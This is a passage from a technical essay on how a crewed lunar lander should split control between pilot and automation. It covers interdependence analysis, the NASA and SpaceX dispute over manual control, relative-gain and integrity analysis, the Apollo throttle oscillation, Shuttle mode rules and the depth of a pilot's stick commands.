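In a companion article, *Measuring Human–Automation Function Allocation* (2014), Pritchett, Kim and Feigh explain that when one agent performs a function and another is responsible for the outcome, the responsible agent has to monitor the other. A simple list of functions leaves out this added work. In the lander table, the builder is responsible for the thrust. If NASA made the commander responsible instead, without reallocating the throttle, the commander would have to monitor the engine more closely and would have less attention for the landing site.

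### What each side must see, predict and direct

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method called interdependence analysis, which starts from the places where one party depends on another. The designer breaks a task into small steps and lists the abilities each step requires. For each step, the designer considers several possible teams, in which one party performs the step and the others support it, and gives each party a colour. For the performer, green means it can do the step alone, yellow that it can do so but not with complete reliability, orange that it needs help, and red that it cannot do the step. The supporters' colours show whether their help is essential, would improve reliability or efficiency, or is unavailable.

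Wherever one party relies on another, the designer asks what each must be able to see of the other's work, what it must be able to predict and how it can direct the other. For the lander, some of the answers might be:

| Function | See | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the site | Pilot sees the hazards the machine has found | Pilot knows which sites the propellant can reach | Pilot can reject the machine's suggestion |
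| Horizontal motion | Machine measures the tilt the pilot commands | Pilot knows where the craft will stop | Pilot can move the stopping point |
| Descent rate and thrust | Pilot sees the target rate and the actual rate | Pilot knows when the engine is nearing its limit | Pilot can change the target |
| Stabilisation | Pilot sees the attitude | Pilot knows when the thrusters are about to fire | Pilot can command a new attitude |

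The proposed division stays the same, but the analysis produces a list of what the displays and controls must provide. It also shows reliance that the first table leaves out. For example, the pilot may need information about stabilisation even though the machine is green for it. In docking simulations by Bailey and colleagues, the autopilot's corrections disturbed the pilots' aim. The most successful display tested showed the pilot when a correction was about to come, but even that did not help greatly.

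Being able to predict where the craft will stop seems to matter more. Kramer and colleagues tested a "hover cue", a green circle on the map that marked where the craft would lose all its horizontal speed. The pilot steered the circle onto the target and held it there. They describe an earlier experiment in which pilots performed better with the circle than with needles showing which attitude to fly. In their own test, with four test pilots and six astronauts, the circle made some sluggish versions of the craft satisfactory to fly, but it could not fully make up for weak thrusters. With the weakest thrusters, some pilots' own corrections still kept the craft swinging.

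Johnson and colleagues used their method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and their team placed first of 26. The teams operated simulated robots in disaster tasks. The result shows that a strong team could work this way, but it is weak evidence that the method caused the win, because the teams also differed in skill and software.

Interdependence analysis seems the most useful of these methods once a designer has a proposal, because it leads to specific features to build and test. Starting with it would be slow, since the number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of steps. Feigh and Pritchett's requirements are quicker to apply and better at identifying when a pilot would be overloaded.

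### The dispute over whether crews need manual control

The lander table is based on the assumption that the pilot should control something. NASA requires this of crewed spacecraft, but NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether SpaceX's lunar lander, a version of its Starship rocket, will comply.

NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency, described the disagreement in report IG-26-004, published on 10 March 2026, and *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), an article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, covers it in detail. NASA requires crewed vehicles to offer manual as well as automatic control in every phase of flight, and its own tracking showed a worsening risk that Starship would not. The auditors warned that if NASA and SpaceX did not agree before the critical design review, a late check of the detailed design, automation might become "the only available landing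 method", or the project could need major design changes at a late stage. They also thought schedule pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask NASA to waive the requirement. Leaving the landing to automation for these reasons would be the kind of allocation by default that Feigh and Pritchett's fifth requirement rules out.

New Space Economy reports that the review had slipped to August 2026 and that NASA staff had helped the lander companies with manual control design. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement as unresolved in May 2026. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement by early December.

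Blue Origin had not made its key decisions about manual control when the auditors reported. NASA has not chosen between the landers either, and said in October 2026 that it would wait until testing showed which was the obvious choice (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). The first Artemis crew to land could therefore have quite different controls depending on which company is ready.

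#### The case for manual control

NASA's main argument is that the crew needs a way to survive if the automation fails or does something unexpected. The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner gives this argument some support. The capsule lost manoeuvrability on its way to the International Space Station but regained control before docking, and NASA classed the flight in its most serious category of mishap. ArcaMax, a news site, credits Starliner's manual controls with helping the astronauts. But manual control can do less when the hardware fails, because the pilot's commands go to the same thrusters as the computer's.

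Experienced crews also value controls they rarely use. When Bailey and colleagues questioned whether pilots needed to control a docking spacecraft's rotation by hand, senior Shuttle commanders firmly opposed removing that ability. They said it had made many missions possible, though crews did not use it often.

According to The Space Review, the auditors also said that all six Apollo landings had to use backup manual controls. "Backup" is misleading if it suggests that the automatic system had failed, since Armstrong used P66 as planned. Apollo is good evidence for letting a crew steer while a computer works the throttle, but it provides almost no evidence about landing with the automation off.

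#### The case for automation

SpaceX does not seem to have published its own account of the dispute, so the case for its approach rests mainly on the record of its Crew Dragon capsule. NASA certified Crew Dragon in 2020, and it had flown 12 crewed missions to and from the space station by 30 September 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The capsule has always docked with the station automatically, ArcaMax reports, and NASA waived the manual control requirement for it. NASA still has not certified Starliner, which has manual control.

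Manual control also has its own dangers. When pilots fell into oscillations with weak thrusters, their attempts to correct the oscillations made them worse. Starship could be harder to land by hand than the simulated craft because its pilot would be looking for rocks from more than three times as high. In the simulator, the pilot's eyes were about 11 metres above the landing gear, while Starship's crew cabin sits above an elevator that is about 35 metres (115 feet) off the ground. Laser sensors and cameras could make up for the extra height, but a computer can use those without a pilot.

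Crew Dragon's record is hard to rely on here because landing on the Moon is a different task. A capsule approaching a station has a known target and can usually back away, while a lander near the ground has little time to abort. SpaceX had also flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried crews, and it will have far less experience landing Starship on the Moon. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing, and that test need not include a return to orbit, according to Smith's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

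A little arithmetic shows how little a short record can prove. If each flight has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* successes in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent, because a system that failed that often would still produce such a record one time in twenty. A single success is compatible with almost any failure rate. NASA's threshold for losing a crew during lunar operations is 1 in 40, and showing by flights alone that a system meets it, with the same confidence, would take about 119 successes in a row. NASA therefore has to rely on analysis and simulation as well. The flight record for manual control is also too short to show this, since Apollo's six successful landings are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

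Automatic landing on the Moon is not yet routine, which is another reason for caution. Four robotic landers had launched under NASA's commercial cargo programme by May 2026. One never reached the Moon, two ended up on their sides, and Firefly's Blue Ghost landed upright. These landers were smaller and cheaper than a crewed one, and nobody can say whether a pilot would have saved the two that fell over.

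The case for giving the first crews some control is stronger than the case for giving them none, because the lander will be new, the ground will be difficult, and no rescue will be possible. That balance could change after a few dozen automatic landings. The same reasons favour giving the crew a control they have practised and can use well, which a full set of manual controls might not be.

### How much control NASA's requirement demands

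Bailey and colleagues quote the requirement in force when they wrote, which covers the spacecraft's "flight path and attitude". Under it, a crew that bypasses the automated guidance must be able to fly any path the flight control system is capable of.

Apollo's P64 would fail this requirement because the crew could only move the landing site, while the automated guidance still flew the craft there. P67, which gave the crew full manual control of throttle and attitude, would meet it. P66 probably would too, since the crew could use the stick and the descent-rate switch to fly any path the engine allowed.

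The doubt about P66 concerns the loop that controlled the throttle. The crew may use that loop if it is part of the flight control system, but must be able to bypass it if it is part of the guidance. The quoted wording doesn't define where flight control ends and guidance begins, so it sets a minimum for the crew's control without specifying whether that minimum includes the throttle.

A companion requirement discourages giving the crew too much to do. Under manual control, the spacecraft must be rated 1, 2 or 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to grade how hard a craft is to fly, from 1 (the best) to 10. A lander with manual throttle and attitude might meet the first requirement by giving the crew complete control, but fail this one because it was too hard to fly. Keeping some functions automatic is one way to meet both, so NASA's rules are compatible with partial handover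 and may even favour it.

The history of Crew Dragon suggests that much of the present dispute is also about how much manual control to give the crew. The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026), a blog post, quotes a news account of how the capsule's controls were chosen. SpaceX first wanted touchscreens with only limited flight commands, while NASA wanted something like joysticks. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then at SpaceX, helped arrange a compromise that let crews fly the capsule manually from the touchscreens. Crew Dragon has both manual controls and a waiver from the manual control requirement, which is possible if the waiver covers only certain phases of flight or certain kinds of command.

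According to ArcaMax, the auditors wrote in the lander audit that NASA and SpaceX disagree over whether the company is meeting "the intent" of the requirement. That wording suggests that the two disagree about what counts as manual control, not about whether Starship will have any. The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers, and NASA agreed. NASA could also make the requirement clearer by listing, for each phase of the landing, which functions the crew must be able to command and which may stay automatic.

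## Checking that the part can be separated from the rest

In the proposed lander, the pilot commands the tilt and the computer controls the thrust. But a single engine both holds the craft up and pushes it sideways, so tilting the craft also affects the vertical motion that the computer uses thrust to control. A designer has to find out how strong this coupling is and whether each automatic loop still works when a person takes over another.

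### How a tilt changes the descent

Suppose the lander is hovering upright, so that its thrust equals its weight. The pilot tilts it by an angle *θ*, and nobody touches the throttle. The upward part of the thrust is now only cos *θ* times the whole. The cosine of 20 degrees is 0.940, so a 20-degree tilt loses about 6 per cent of the lift, and the craft accelerates downwards at:

*g* × (1 − cos *θ*) = 1.62 × 0.060 = 0.098 metres per second squared

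After ten seconds it is descending about 1 metre per second faster. That increase is slightly more than the entire descent rate of Apollo's automatic landing program, which was 3 feet (0.9 metres) per second.

An automatic throttle prevents this by raising the thrust until its upward part equals the weight again. The thrust must then be 1 / cos *θ* times the weight, which at 20 degrees is an increase of 6.4 per cent. The increase is larger than the loss because the extra thrust is tilted too.

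| Tilt | Lift lost at fixed thrust | Extra descent speed after 10 seconds | Extra thrust needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.5% | 0.25 m/s | 1.5% |
| 20° | 6.0% | 1.0 m/s | 6.4% |
| 30° | 13.4% | 2.2 m/s | 15.5% |
| 45° | 29.3% | 4.7 m/s | 41.4% |

With the throttle loop running, the descent rate hardly changes and the pilot does not need to think about lift. The loop also makes the tilt more effective. At fixed thrust, a 20-degree tilt accelerates the craft sideways at *g* × sin *θ*, or 0.55 metres per second squared. With the automatic throttle, the acceleration is *g* × tan *θ*, or 0.59. If a pilot trained with the automatic throttle and then lost it, the craft would sink in every turn and move sideways less than the pilot expected.

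### The relative gain

Operators of chemical plants often switch one loop to manual while the others keep running, so process engineers have a standard test for this problem. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, explain it, crediting a 1966 paper by Bristol. The test is based on gains. A gain is how far a quantity eventually moves when a control moves by one unit. Two controls, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and two quantities, *y*₁ and *y*₂, have four gains between them:

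*y*₁ = *a* × *u*₁ + *b* × *u*₂

*y*₂ = *c* × *u*₁ + *d* × *u*₂

Loop 1 uses *u*₁ to hold *y*₁, and loop 2 uses *u*₂ to hold *y*₂. The gains *b* and *c* are the coupling.

If loop 2 is on manual and its control stays put, moving *u*₁ by one unit moves *y*₁ by *a*. If loop 2 is automatic, it responds, because *u*₁ has also moved *y*₂ by *c*. To bring *y*₂ back, loop 2 moves *u*₂ by −*c*/*d*, which moves *y*₁ by a further −*bc*/*d*. The relative gain is the ratio of the two results:

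*λ* = *a* / (*a* − *bc*/*d*)

The relative gain array lists this ratio for every pairing of a control with a quantity. Each row and each column adds up to 1, so with two loops a single number determines the whole array.

If *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 2, raising *u*₁ by one unit raises *y*₁ by 2 and *y*₂ by 1. Loop 2 lowers *u*₂ by 0.5 to cancel the rise in *y*₂, which also lowers *y*₁ by 0.5. Loop 1 therefore has a gain of 1.5. When a person switches loop 2 to manual, the gain becomes 2, so the relative gain is 2 / 1.5, or 1.33. Loop 1 then reacts a third more strongly, which a controller with a reasonable safety margin should tolerate.

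With *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, each control affects the other loop's quantity more than its own. Raising *u*₁ by one unit raises *y*₁ by 1 and *y*₂ by 2. Loop 2 responds by lowering *u*₂ by 2 units, which lowers *y*₁ by 4. The gain from *u*₁ to *y*₁ is therefore 1 with loop 2 on manual and −3 with it on automatic, so the relative gain is 1/(−3), or about −0.33.

An engineer who tunes loop 1 with both loops running will see *y*₁ fall whenever *u*₁ rises, and will set the controller to lower *u*₁ to raise *y*₁. Suppose it lowers *u*₁ by 0.1 each second for every unit that *y*₁ is below its target. If *y*₁ starts one unit below, it rises by 0.3 in the first second and the error shrinks to 0.7. But if a person has switched loop 2 to manual, lowering *u*₁ also lowers *y*₁, so *y*₁ falls by 0.1 in the first second and the error grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and so on.

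Both examples describe the same plant with its controls assigned differently. If loop 1 in the second example used *u*₂ and loop 2 used *u*₁, the gains would match those in the first example. A negative relative gain may therefore mean only that the designer has paired the controls with the wrong quantities.

| Relative gain | Effect on an automatic loop when the other loop goes to manual |
|---|---|
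| Close to 1 | Its gain hardly changes |
| Between 0 and 1 | Its gain falls, so it corrects errors more slowly (at 0.5, the gain halves) |
| Above 1 | Its gain rises, so it may overreact (at 5, the gain is five times as large) |
| Negative | Its gain changes sign, so it drives the wrong way |

### Integrity

A control system has integrity if it stays stable when people take individual controllers out of service and bring them back. Skogestad and Postlethwaite also count a controller as out of service when its actuator reaches its limit, because the loop can no longer respond. An engine already at full thrust can therefore destabilize the system just as a pilot switching the throttle to manual can, even though nobody chose to take the controller out of service.

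A system has a stronger property, decentralised integral controllability, if engineers can design controllers with integral action for every loop so that the system stays stable when anyone turns each loop down separately, by any amount from full strength to zero. Integral action is the term in the cruise control formula that keeps growing while any gap remains. For two loops on a stable plant, such controllers exist exactly when the steady-state relative gain is positive. The plant in the examples has this property with the first assignment of controls but not with the second.

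If a loop's relative gain is negative, at least one of three things must be true: the whole system is unstable with every loop on, that loop is unstable by itself, or the other loops become unstable without it. Engineers can tune the second example to work with both loops on, but at least one loop will then be unstable by itself. Tests of full automation and full manual control would both miss this fault, because it would appear only in a partial handover.

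A positive relative gain does not guarantee good performance. In the lecture slides *Decentralized control and decoupling*, Johansson pairs the controls of a domestic heating system according to the relative gain array. Each loop behaves well alone, but interactions between the loops ruin the performance when they run together. Engineers therefore still have to test the combinations they intend to allow.

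The number of combinations grows quickly. In *Integrity of systems under decentralized integral control* (Kariwala, Forbes and Meadows, 2005), a full check covers every group of two or more loops, which for *M* loops makes:

2^*M* − (*M* + 1)

Two loops need 1 check, four need 11 and ten need 1,013. Kariwala and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also cite an algorithm that quickly handled some test cases with up to 100 loops. A lander with a handful of functions is small enough to check easily.

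### The relative gain of tilt and thrust

The lander's relative gain takes only a few lines to work out. Suppose the craft is already tilted by *θ*, with enough thrust to hold its weight, and the pilot tilts it slightly further. With the throttle fixed, the sideways acceleration grows by *g* for each radian of extra tilt (a radian is about 57 degrees). With the throttle loop on, it follows *g* × tan *θ*, which grows by *g* / cos² *θ* per radian. The ratio is:

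*λ* = cos² *θ*

The relative gain is 1 when the craft is upright and 0.88 at 20 degrees. Taking the throttle away from the computer at 20 degrees would weaken the pilot's sideways control by only 12 per cent. By this test, Apollo's division of control in the last minutes was good.

At 45 degrees the relative gain is 0.5, and at 80 degrees, when the engine points almost horizontally, it is 0.03. A craft braking from orbit flies at steep angles like that, where the throttle mostly controls forward speed and the tilt mostly controls the rate of descent. The P66 assignment would be a poor choice there. The gains in the test describe small changes around one operating condition, so a designer has to recalculate them for each stage of the landing.

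### Where the test can mislead

The relative gain at steady state can miss coupling at the speeds at which the person and the automation will act, so it should be calculated at those speeds. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a large pressure vessel of the kind used offshore to separate oil from gas. One valve controls the outflow of liquid and another the outflow of vapour. For very slow and very fast changes, using the liquid valve to control the liquid volume has a relative gain of 1. For swings lasting about ten minutes, the relative gain falls to about 0.25, while using the vapour valve to control the liquid volume has a relative gain of 0.75.

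One-way coupling does not show up in the relative gain. If *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, the relative gain is exactly 1, yet *u*₁ disturbs *y*₂ five times as strongly as it moves *y*₁. When both loops are equally fast, changing the target of loop 1 back and forth can disturb *y*₂ by about two and a half times the size of the change. Loop 1 has to be about five times slower than loop 2 to keep the disturbance no larger than the change.

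The docking craft that Bailey and colleagues simulated may have had this kind of coupling. Moving the craft sideways also turned it, but turning it would not have moved it sideways if the thrusters fired in balanced pairs. The relative gain would then have been 1, even though the coupling troubled the pilots.

On an unstable plant, one that runs away without control, the sign rule can reverse. Hovd and Skogestad (1994), in *Pairing Criteria for Decentralized Control of Unstable Plants*, give a two-loop example where the usual rule favours a pairing with a relative gain of 1.13 over one with −0.13. The favoured pairing must be unstable for some combination of running loops, while the rejected one works with either loop alone or both together.

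Preserving integrity can also make such a plant respond slowly. In a chemical reactor that Hovd and Skogestad examine, one pairing stays stable with any one or two of its three loops switched off, but its slowest response takes around 10,000 minutes, or a week. They suggest that engineers might reasonably give up integrity there and choose a faster pairing. An unstable plant must always be under control, so no pairing can make it safe with every loop off. Engineers usually stabilise the plant with an inner loop that stays on, then test the stabilised system. Apollo's commander likewise flew the craft through an autopilot that kept it steady.

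For partial handover, the most important gap in Skogestad and Postlethwaite's test is that the control stays fixed when a loop is on manual, whereas a pilot who has taken over keeps moving it and so acts like a controller whose strength varies. They note that people may perform any of the tasks in a control system, and that dividing tasks between operators and automation is very important, but they leave the subject outside their book.

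In the second worked example this could be dangerous. Suppose a person runs loop 2 and lowers *u*₂ by a third of a unit for every unit that *y*₂ rises. If the automation raises *u*₁ by one unit, *y*₂ settles 1.5 units higher and the person has lowered *u*₂ by half a unit. The effect on *y*₁ is then 1 − 2 × 0.5, which is zero, so the automatic loop has lost all lasting control of *y*₁. A stronger reaction from the person would reverse the sign of the loop's gain, while a weaker one would restore some of that control. Only tests with people can show how strongly they will react.

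### The Apollo throttle oscillation

Apollo's designers knew that tilting the craft changed its lift, and the throttle loop corrected for that. They missed a second link between pitch and thrust, which ran through the sensors.

The computer judged its vertical motion using accelerometers in a unit mounted above the craft's centre of mass and about four feet in front of it. When the commander pitched the craft, the unit moved up or down like one end of a seesaw, even if the craft as a whole was descending steadily. The computer took this for real vertical motion and changed the thrust. The false speed was the distance multiplied by the rate of rotation, so pitching at 14 degrees per second, or 0.25 radians per second, produced an error of:

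4 × 0.25 = 1 foot per second

*Rate of Descent (ROD) Mode Stability and Performance Analysis* (Schindwolf, 1970), a memo from the lander's builder, Grumman, also puts the errors at around 1 foot per second, which equals one click of the descent-rate switch.

Eyles recounts that after Apollo 12, Clint Tillman, also at Grumman, noticed throttle swings of about 5 per cent in simulations. He then looked at the flight data from Apollo 11 and 12, where the swings were about 25 per cent of the engine's thrust from peak to trough. Schindwolf gives 2,500 pounds for Apollo 12, while Sorensen (1970), in *Linear Stability Analysis of LM Rate-of-Descent Guidance Equations*, gives 2,000. By Schindwolf's figures, the swings were nearly as large as the thrust the craft needed to hover, which was about 2,700 pounds.

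#### The wrong engine lag

The moving sensors started the swings, but an error in how the computer measured thrust kept them going. Klumpp's *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance* (1971) describes how the throttle routine compared the thrust required by the guidance with the present thrust and commanded the difference. The routine calculated the present thrust from the speed gained since the last accelerometer reading. A throttle change made partway through that interval had acted for only part of it, so the computer had to add an allowance for the missing part. The allowance depended on how quickly the engine responded.

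The official document gave the engine's lag as 0.3 seconds. Eyles, who programmed the routine, tried several allowances for the lag in a simulation that used this figure. Allowing 0.1 seconds reduced the oscillation and 0.2 seemed to remove it, so Eyles used 0.2. But engineers had since improved the engine without updating the document, and the real lag was about 0.075 seconds.

According to Sorensen's figures, the computer took a reading every second and sent its throttle command 0.3 seconds later. The real lag was 0.075 seconds, so by the next reading the change had acted for 1 − 0.3 − 0.075, or 0.625 seconds. The computer assumed a lag of 0.2 seconds, which gave 0.5 seconds, and it therefore overestimated every change by an eighth. After raising the thrust by 400 pounds, it overestimated the thrust by 50 pounds and its next command was too low, while after a reduction its next command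 was too high.

Sorensen calculated how quickly a disturbance would fade in this loop. With the flown value, the slowest-fading part shrank to 0.84 of its size each second. Solving the same equations with other values gives:

| Engine lag assumed by the software | Size after one second | Size after five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 seconds, the true value | 0.49 | 3% |
| 0.2 seconds, as flown | 0.84 | 41% |
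| 0.3 seconds, as documented | 1.10 | 161% |

The last row agrees with Klumpp's analysis, reported by Eyles, that the throttle would have been unstable if the software had used the documented lag. That value was apparently correct, but it would have worked less well than the wrong value the software used. A swing that grows by 10 per cent a second doubles in about seven seconds, so it could have reached the throttle's limits well within Armstrong's 140 seconds in P66.

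Eyles concludes that an abort would have been inevitable and invites someone with no personal stake to check the theory. The instability seems well established, but the abort is less certain because the crew could have tried taking over the throttle in P67, despite the workload.

Sorensen only partly blames the engine lag, because the computer may also have sent its commands sooner than expected. If the delay was 0.1 seconds instead of 0.3, the flown software would have left 97 per cent of a disturbance after each second. With no delay, the disturbance would have grown. Apollo 11 may therefore have been closer to instability than it appears from the table.

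#### Why nobody caught it, and the fixes

The relative gain would not have revealed the sensor problem, because the false reading disappeared as soon as the craft stopped pitching and so had no effect at steady state. Grumman's laboratory simulator left out the effect of the unit's position, so it could not reveal the problem either. Schindwolf traced the smaller swings in the simulator to rounding in the timing of its simulated accelerometer signals. The rounding caused speed errors of up to a quarter of a foot per second, enough to disturb a loop that was slow to settle.

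The programmers subtracted the unit's own swinging from the measurements and corrected the figure for engine lag. Schindwolf expected the two changes together to cut the swings in thrust from 2,500 pounds to 300 or 400. Neither correction was ready for Apollo 13, which never attempted its landing.

The simulators had also missed the link created by propellant sloshing in the tanks. According to Ragsdale, Apollo 10 showed that the sloshing made the thrusters fire more than planned, and the real craft oscillated more than the simulated one, especially when a pilot controlled the attitude. Engineers added baffles to the tanks after Apollo 11. Even functions with no physical connection can interfere if they share a computer, as the alarms on Apollo 11 showed.

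A designer can look for links like these by moving each control in turn, both quickly and slowly, and recording every measurement and actuator command, including those that should not change. The tests need the real craft or a simulator that models each sensor's position.

### The Space Shuttle's rules

On the lunar module, the commander could set pitch (nose up or down), roll (tilting to one side) and yaw (turning left or right) to automatic or manual separately. Ragsdale explains that Space Shuttle pilots could fly pitch by hand while the computer flew roll and yaw, or the reverse, but roll and yaw always had to be in the same mode.

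The reason was aerodynamic coupling. When a winged craft yaws, air flows differently over its two wings and tends to roll it, and rolling tends to make it yaw in turn. The Moon has no air to link the two motions, which helps to explain why the lunar module did not need the rule.

The Shuttle also had a speedbrake, a surface that increased drag. It could be manual or automatic when pitch was manual, but it had to be automatic when pitch was automatic. If all four functions had been independent, there would have been 2⁴, or 16, combinations. The two rules left six:

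| Roll and yaw | Pitch | Speedbrake |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Automatic | Manual | Automatic |
| Automatic | Manual | Manual |
| Manual | Automatic | Automatic |
| Manual | Manual | Automatic |
| Manual | Manual | Manual |

Four of the six are partial handovers. Ragsdale does not explain the speedbrake rule. The Shuttle landed as a glider, so pitch and drag together determined its speed and its path to the runway. A pilot flying pitch by hand could see how the automatic speedbrake was affecting the speed and adjust. The automatic pitch controller probably relied on the speedbrake following the computer's plan, and a pilot could have upset that plan by moving the speedbrake independently. Airliners have a similar link between pitch and engine thrust, which contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in 2013.

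The relative gain alone could not have produced the speedbrake rule. With two loops, it has the same value for both, so it cannot show that one may be manual on its own but the other may not. That difference depends on whether the pilot or the computer is better at adapting to what the other does.

### Group, compensate or forbid

The simplest way to deal with strong coupling is to group the coupled parts, so that the person takes all of them or none, as with the Shuttle's roll and yaw. Grouping also reduces the testing. Under Kariwala and colleagues' formula, four separate loops need 11 checks, but three groups need only 4. But grouping gives the person more to do. Grouping the lander's tilt and thrust, for example, would mean returning to P67 and its workload.

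The automation can also compensate by cancelling the effect of the person's actions, as the Apollo throttle did for tilt. Compensation can begin before an error appears, which Johansson calls feedforward. In the first worked example, raising *u*₁ by one unit disturbs *y*₂ by one unit, so the automation can lower *u*₂ by half a unit at the same time. If *u*₂ has 20 per cent less effect than expected, the correction still removes 80 per cent of the disturbance.

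Compensation works badly when the relative gain is large. Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the gains of a distillation column as *a* = 87.8, *b* = −86.4, *c* = 108.2 and *d* = −109.6, which makes the relative gain about 35. To keep *y*₂ still while *u*₁ rises by one unit, the automation must raise *u*₂ by 108.2 / 109.6, or 0.987. The net effect on *y*₁ is:

87.8 − 86.4 × 0.987 = 2.5

The two controls almost cancel each other, so if the actuator for *u*₂ moves 5 per cent further than commanded, the result becomes −1.8 and *y*₁ moves the wrong way. Skogestad and Postlethwaite advise against this form of compensation when relative gains are large, and treat values of about 5 to 10 or more as a warning.

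An extra inner loop sometimes removes the interaction. For the pressure vessel, they recommend measuring the liquid flow and adding a fast loop to hold it. The vapour valve then no longer affects the liquid volume, and the obvious pairing becomes the best one. In general, they recommend that a fast loop respond about five times as quickly as the slower loop that supplies its setpoint, so that neither disturbs the other much. A person who gives setpoints to a fast automatic loop is often slow enough to provide this separation.

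The designer can also forbid a combination, as the Shuttle's speedbrake rule did. This may be necessary when two loops control the same thing. When Apollo 11's lunar module docked with the command module after leaving the Moon, the two craft were slightly misaligned and each was holding its own attitude. Ragsdale describes thrusters on both craft briefly firing against each other until Armstrong turned off attitude hold in the lunar module. Each system had worked well while the craft were apart, but once joined, the craft could not hold two different attitudes. A rule against having both systems on after contact would have prevented the conflict, but nobody had anticipated it.

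For the new lander's tilt and thrust, compensation is the best choice, because the relative gain is close to 1 at the angles a pilot would use near the ground. It works only while the engine has thrust to spare. If the engine can produce at most *k* times the thrust needed to hover, the largest tilt at which it can still hold the craft up satisfies:

cos *θ* = 1 / *k*

An engine with 20 per cent spare thrust reaches its limit at about 34 degrees. The software should cap the pilot's command somewhat below that angle, because the computer also needs spare thrust to slow the descent.

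## Choosing how direct the person's command should be

When a pilot controls the lander's horizontal motion, moving the stick might pick a new landing spot, set a speed across the ground, set an angle of tilt, set a rate of rotation or fire the thrusters directly. The designer has to choose among these commands, which are listed from least to most direct. With a less direct command, the automation does more of the work, so the pilot has less to do but depends on more software.

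### Counting the integrations

Depth matters because of the integrations between the pilot's hand and the craft's position. An integration adds up a quantity over time, as speed adds up to distance. A hovering craft that moves by tilting has four in a row:

1. The thrusters give the craft an angular acceleration, which adds up to a rate of rotation.
2. The rate of rotation adds up to an angle of tilt.
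3. The tilt gives the craft a sideways acceleration, which adds up to a speed.
4. The speed adds up to a distance.

A pilot who fires the thrusters directly has to work through all four. If the pilot can command a rate of rotation instead, the autopilot handles the first and leaves the pilot the other three.

| The stick commands | Integrations left to the pilot | Pushes needed to move right and stop |
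|---|---|---|
| Thruster firing | 4 | Right, left, right, left |
| Rate of rotation | 3 | Right, left, right |
| Attitude (tilt) | 2 | Right, left |
| Velocity | 1 | Right |
| Destination | 0 | None, once the pilot has picked the spot |

The last column gives the fewest pushes needed to leave the craft upright and at rest. With rate command, the pilot pushes right to tilt the craft, left to swing it past upright so that it brakes, and right again to level it.

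Suppose the pilot pushes the stick for one second and lets go, and the autopilot responds instantly. With direct firing at 4.3 degrees per second squared, the craft is still turning when the push ends, and ten seconds later it has tilted by about 45 degrees. A rate command of 5 degrees per second leaves it tilted by 5 degrees, and on the Moon that tilt would have it moving at 1.4 metres per second after ten seconds and still speeding up. An attitude command of 5 degrees leaves it level but drifting at 0.14 metres per second. A velocity command of 1 metre per second moves it one metre and stops it.

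A real craft responds more slowly, because it still has to tilt one way to speed up and the other way to brake. With velocity command, the autopilot makes those movements for the pilot.

### Why each integration makes control harder

When a pilot moves the stick smoothly back and forth, each integration delays the response by a quarter of a cycle, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. In an eight-second cycle, that is two seconds. Two integrations delay it by half a cycle, so the craft is furthest left when the stick is furthest right.

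A pilot who pushes only in proportion to the error then acts like a spring. The push moves the craft back towards the target but doesn't slow it as it arrives, so the craft overshoots and swings back. Any delay in the pilot's reactions makes the swings grow. To stop them, the pilot also has to respond to the craft's speed. With a third integration, the pilot has to watch the tilt as well, and with a fourth, the rate of rotation too.

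According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control I*, people track changes in position best, then speed, then acceleration. They follow a target with a delay of about 0.15 to 0.3 seconds when there is at most one integration, and 0.4 to 0.5 seconds when there are two. They can make at most about two corrections a second. The slides advise designers to avoid two or more integrations because the near-constant monitoring they require leaves less attention for other tasks.

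By that advice, the three integrations Apollo commanders faced were too many. Pilots cope by controlling the tilt quickly, using the tilt to control the speed, and using the speed to reach the right place. Armstrong had instruments for the first two steps, an attitude ball for tilt and a pair of crossed needles for forward and sideways speed.

Pilots can also anticipate the craft's motion. Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, describes a model by the engineer Duane McRuer in which the person and the machine together behave like one integration with a delay. If the machine contributes more than one integration, the person has to cancel the extra ones by responding to where the craft is going. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a display that predicts the craft's motion helps people do this.

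An experiment by Seyyed Mousavi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Characteristics That Make Linear Time-Invariant Dynamic Systems Difficult for Humans to Control*, suggests that a machine's lag affects how hard it is to control more than its complexity does. They had 55 people use a joystick to make one object on a screen follow another, 40 times each over a week. The people were split into five groups, and the object responded to the joystick differently for each group. After practice, the two groups whose systems lagged most had clearly larger errors than the two whose systems lagged least. One of the two easiest systems was mathematically more complex than the other, but it had no extra lag and was about as easy to control.

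Unlike a hovering craft, all five systems settled by themselves if the joystick stayed still, so the experiment does not measure how much harder a true integration makes control. But it does help explain why a complicated autopilot can make a craft easier to fly.

### Rate command in the lunar module

Armstrong flew P66 with rate-command attitude-hold, in which moving the stick sets a speed of rotation and releasing it makes the autopilot hold the current attitude. The thresholds in the last step come from *Improved Lunar Lander Handling Qualities through Control Response Type and Display Enhancements*, in which Mueller, Bilimoria and Frost simulated a lander with control logic based on Apollo data.

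1. The commander pushes the stick out of its detent, a small central zone with a lighter spring, so that the hand can feel when a command begins.
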